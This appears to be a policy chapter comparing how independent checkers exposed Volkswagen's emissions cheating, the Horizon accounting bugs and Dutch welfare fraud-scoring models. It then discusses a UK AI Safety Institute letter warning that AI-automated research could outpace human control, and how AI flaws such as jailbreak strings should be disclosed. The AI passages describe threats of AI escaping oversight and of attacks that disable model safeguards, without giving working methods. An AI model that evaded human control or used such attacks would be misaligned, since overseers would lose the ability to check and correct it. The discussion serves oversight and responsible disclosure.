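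In 2013 the engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in California, using a portable instrument that samples a car's exhaust as it drives. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, let them use its laboratory for the official test, which both Volkswagens passed. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the instrument was not simply reading high.

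ICCT published the results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers. Results from two cars could not establish how half a million others performed, and the engineers had no evidence that anyone had cheated. Volkswagen blamed the results on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. That December it began recalling nearly 500,000 American cars for a software update.

The California regulator tested updated Volkswagen cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. Its engineers then varied the laboratory test to find out why the cars behaved differently. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the official test, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission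 controls fully only during the test.

Sixteen months after ICCT's report, Volkswagen admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Fines, repairs and compensation have cost the company more than €30 billion.

The university's skill and access to public roads would not have been enough without the regulators, who could test more cars, check whether the promised repair worked, and withhold an approval that Volkswagen needed. In Europe, the European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars exceeded legal emissions limits on the road, often several times over. The national authorities that approved cars did not respond in the same way, and a European Parliament inquiry later criticised them for failing to look for cheating software.

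### The Post Office's Horizon system

British post offices began using Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Relying on Horizon's figures, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

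The courts trusted the software partly because of a change in the law. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters could rarely produce any, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. Many also heard from the helpline that nobody else had the problem, so they did not know to look for a pattern.

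Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to prison in November 2010 while pregnant. Her defence's expert had asked for more of Horizon's records. Fujitsu and the Post Office already knew of a bug that could make a branch's accounts wrong, but did not tell her defence.

In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In July 2013 the accountants reported that they had so far found no system-wide fault, but they disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches and criticised how the Post Office investigated shortfalls. The same month, a barrister warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not tell the people the witness had helped to convict. It also refused to give Second Sight the full prosecution files, and in March 2015 it ended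 the firm's contract, just before the accountants finished a far more critical report.

The subpostmasters got further by suing. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, led 555 claimants in a civil case that began in 2016 with money from a litigation funder. The court could order the Post Office to hand over documents, so the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, was able to study Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 the judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that there was a material risk of bugs causing shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but about four-fifths of that went to legal and funding costs.

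The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024, a few months after a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue. The magazine Computer Weekly had first reported subpostmasters' complaints fifteen years earlier.

The rule on computer evidence has proved harder to change than the verdicts. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025, and when the consultation closed that April, courts were still presuming that computers worked. In 2021, the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues had proposed replacing the rule with a requirement that anyone relying on computer records first disclose the system's known errors and show how its owner managed them. The ministry wanted to leave routine material such as text messages out of any reform to avoid delaying trials. A benefit claimant accused because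 of a fraud score would need such a disclosure rule as much as Misra did.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 benefit recipients each year by their supposed risk of fraud, and called in many of the highest scorers. The consultancy Accenture had built the first version. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked authorities in several European countries for the code and data behind such systems. Most refused, but Rotterdam released its model after long negotiations. The reporters then found the training data, records of 12,707 past investigations, which the city had apparently left by mistake in the code behind some charts it sent them.

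The reporters could run the city's model on their own computers and score any invented person, which is how they discovered that sex and poor Dutch affected the score. They also found that the inputs included the length of a person's last relationship and a caseworker's opinion of the person's appearance. The test established how the model scored people, but it could not show how many people the city had wrongly investigated, because a higher score does not prove that an investigation was wrong. The reporters published their method so that others could check it.

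The model was no longer running when the story appeared in March 2023. Rotterdam had suspended it in 2021, the year its own audit office warned that it could produce biased results. The auditors had a right to see the records, and the council was expected to answer them. The journalists showed people in other cities how such a model works in detail.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check. Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in June 2025, after the city gave them extensive access. Smart Check used 15 inputs and left out sex and nationality, but an early version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The city's engineers greatly reduced the difference by giving some training cases more weight than others. When they tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged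 Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications worth investigating.

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check that November, after spending about €500,000. The city had the skill, access and power it needed, and stopping was easy because caseworkers still knew how to do the job without the model. A council representing benefit recipients had opposed the project from the start because it believed the city should not treat applicants as suspects, an objection that a successful pilot would not have answered.

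### AISI's letter to the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's directors, dated their four-page letter Sunday 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day at Burnham's request. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that it drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year.
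2. If this continues, AI may one day build more capable AI with no human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement. Partial automation is already a risk, because models may produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then rely on other AI systems to do the checking, and a missed error could affect the next generation of models.
3. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what these can do. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors also warn that signs of self-improvement may appear only once it has begun.
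4. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", in words that The Straits Times quotes, and nobody has reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The directors did not claim to know this would happen. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the phrase "highly uncertain" twice, once about how far automation will go and once about whether AI will outpace human control. Inc. Russia adds that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. No company had reported fully automating the development of a new model.

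Much of the evidence on automation came from the companies' own assessments. AISI's independent evidence is stronger on abilities than on self-improvement. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February was doubling in less than five months. That is a good reason to worry about cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that models are close to improving themselves.

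On 30 November, when he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees, Burnham said he would chair the new Cabinet committee on AI himself and use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street lists four principles for it:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
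- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Manchester summit will be held on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK.

Some measures in the same statement cannot have resulted from the letter. The Budget had already provided £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, and a bill on the security of essential services was already planned. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter.

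A cyberattack had meanwhile forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thinks it took both the attack and the letter to engage him. That seems right, since the attack gave voters a reason to care about an otherwise abstract warning.

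The letter therefore helped produce a quick political response, but it has not yet led to a binding rule. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's planned standards, which will cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management, are voluntary. The Manchester Compact would need US support, but WSOC-TV (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. It also reports that, on the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model to strengthen its safety. There is no sign that the letter caused the delay, and no British law could have required it.

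### Skill, access and power in the four cases

| Case | Who had the skill | Who had access | Who could act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | University engineers, then regulators | Anyone with a car and the instrument | Regulators, by refusing approval | Admission 16 months after publication |
| Horizon | Second Sight, then Jason Coyne | Fujitsu and the Post Office, until a court ordered disclosure | Courts, then Parliament | Judgment more than six years after Second Sight's first report |
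| Rotterdam | City auditors, then journalists | Auditors by right, journalists by request | The city | Model suspended in 2021, two years before the journalists published |
| AISI's letter | AISI and the companies | AISI by agreement; the companies in full | The prime minister over his government; the companies over their models | Political promises within a day, no binding rule so far |

Volkswagen and Horizon differ most in who had to explain an odd result. The regulators would not let Volkswagen sell its new diesels until it explained why their emissions were different in the laboratory and on the road. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster had to account for it without the records that might have explained it. A public body can decide in advance who must explain odd results from the AI systems it buys. The benefits agency's contract could say that if an auditor finds an unexplained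 pattern in the fraud score, the agency suspends the score until the consultancy explains the pattern.

A second body with its own access also helped. California's engineers did not have to rely on the university's account, and Coyne did not have to rely on Second Sight's. AISI has its own testers, but it still depends heavily on what the companies choose to tell it about what happens inside them.

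Four hand-picked cases cannot prove a general rule, and because all four are famous, they leave out findings that were successfully buried. Volkswagen had also broken a numerical limit, which made the regulators' job easier than enforcing a vague duty to build safe AI would be. The outcomes are hard to compare too, because a company's confession and a prime minister's promise are different kinds of success. The cases are more useful as a reason to ask, before a check begins, who will have to explain a bad result and what the person receiving it can refuse to approve, fund or buy.

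### When publishing can do harm

Publishing a flaw may warn the people at risk, but it may also teach somebody how to exploit it. Software security researchers argued about this for years, and most now practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker about the flaw privately, set a deadline, and publish when the deadline passes, whether or not a fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

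The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a software company about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. It leaves out the technical details so that users learn a problem exists without attackers learning much they could use.

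This practice suits some AI faults better than others. A company can often change the filters on a model it hosts within days, but no repair will reach every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. One attack may also work against several companies' models, so all those companies need warning. Andy Zou and colleagues found such an attack, which used strings of odd characters, and shared their results with the affected companies before publishing in 2023. Many faults in public services involve no attacker, so keeping them secret mainly protects the people responsible.

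| Finding | Who could exploit it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong appeal deadlines | Nobody | Everything, after a short time for the supplier to correct errors |
| A fraud score flags people who fled violent partners | Perhaps a few fraudsters, if they learn the exact weights | The error rates and the method, but not necessarily every weight |
| A prompt switches off a model's safeguards | Many people, at once | A notice within a week; the method after a repair or 90 days |
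| A model gives real help with a biological weapon | Very few people, with possibly terrible results | The conclusion; details only to the developer and responsible officials |

The objection to any delay in publishing is that companies and governments will claim a security risk whenever a finding embarrasses them. The Post Office had commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet about known bugs, and people went to prison. A checker should therefore let the provider dispute the method but not whether to publish the conclusion. It should ask a third party, such as a national cybersecurity centre, to settle disputes over details. Long delays are seldom necessary. UK AISI took only a week to publish an account of its own testing incident, although it embarrassed the institute.

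People harmed by a system's errors should hear about the findings before the public does. If the benefits agency's chatbot answers 20,000 appeals questions a year and gets 1.5% of the deadlines wrong, it has misinformed about 300 people in the past year. Switching it off won't help them, so the agency should also search the chatbot's logs, write to everyone it can trace, and ask the appeals tribunal to accept their late appeals.
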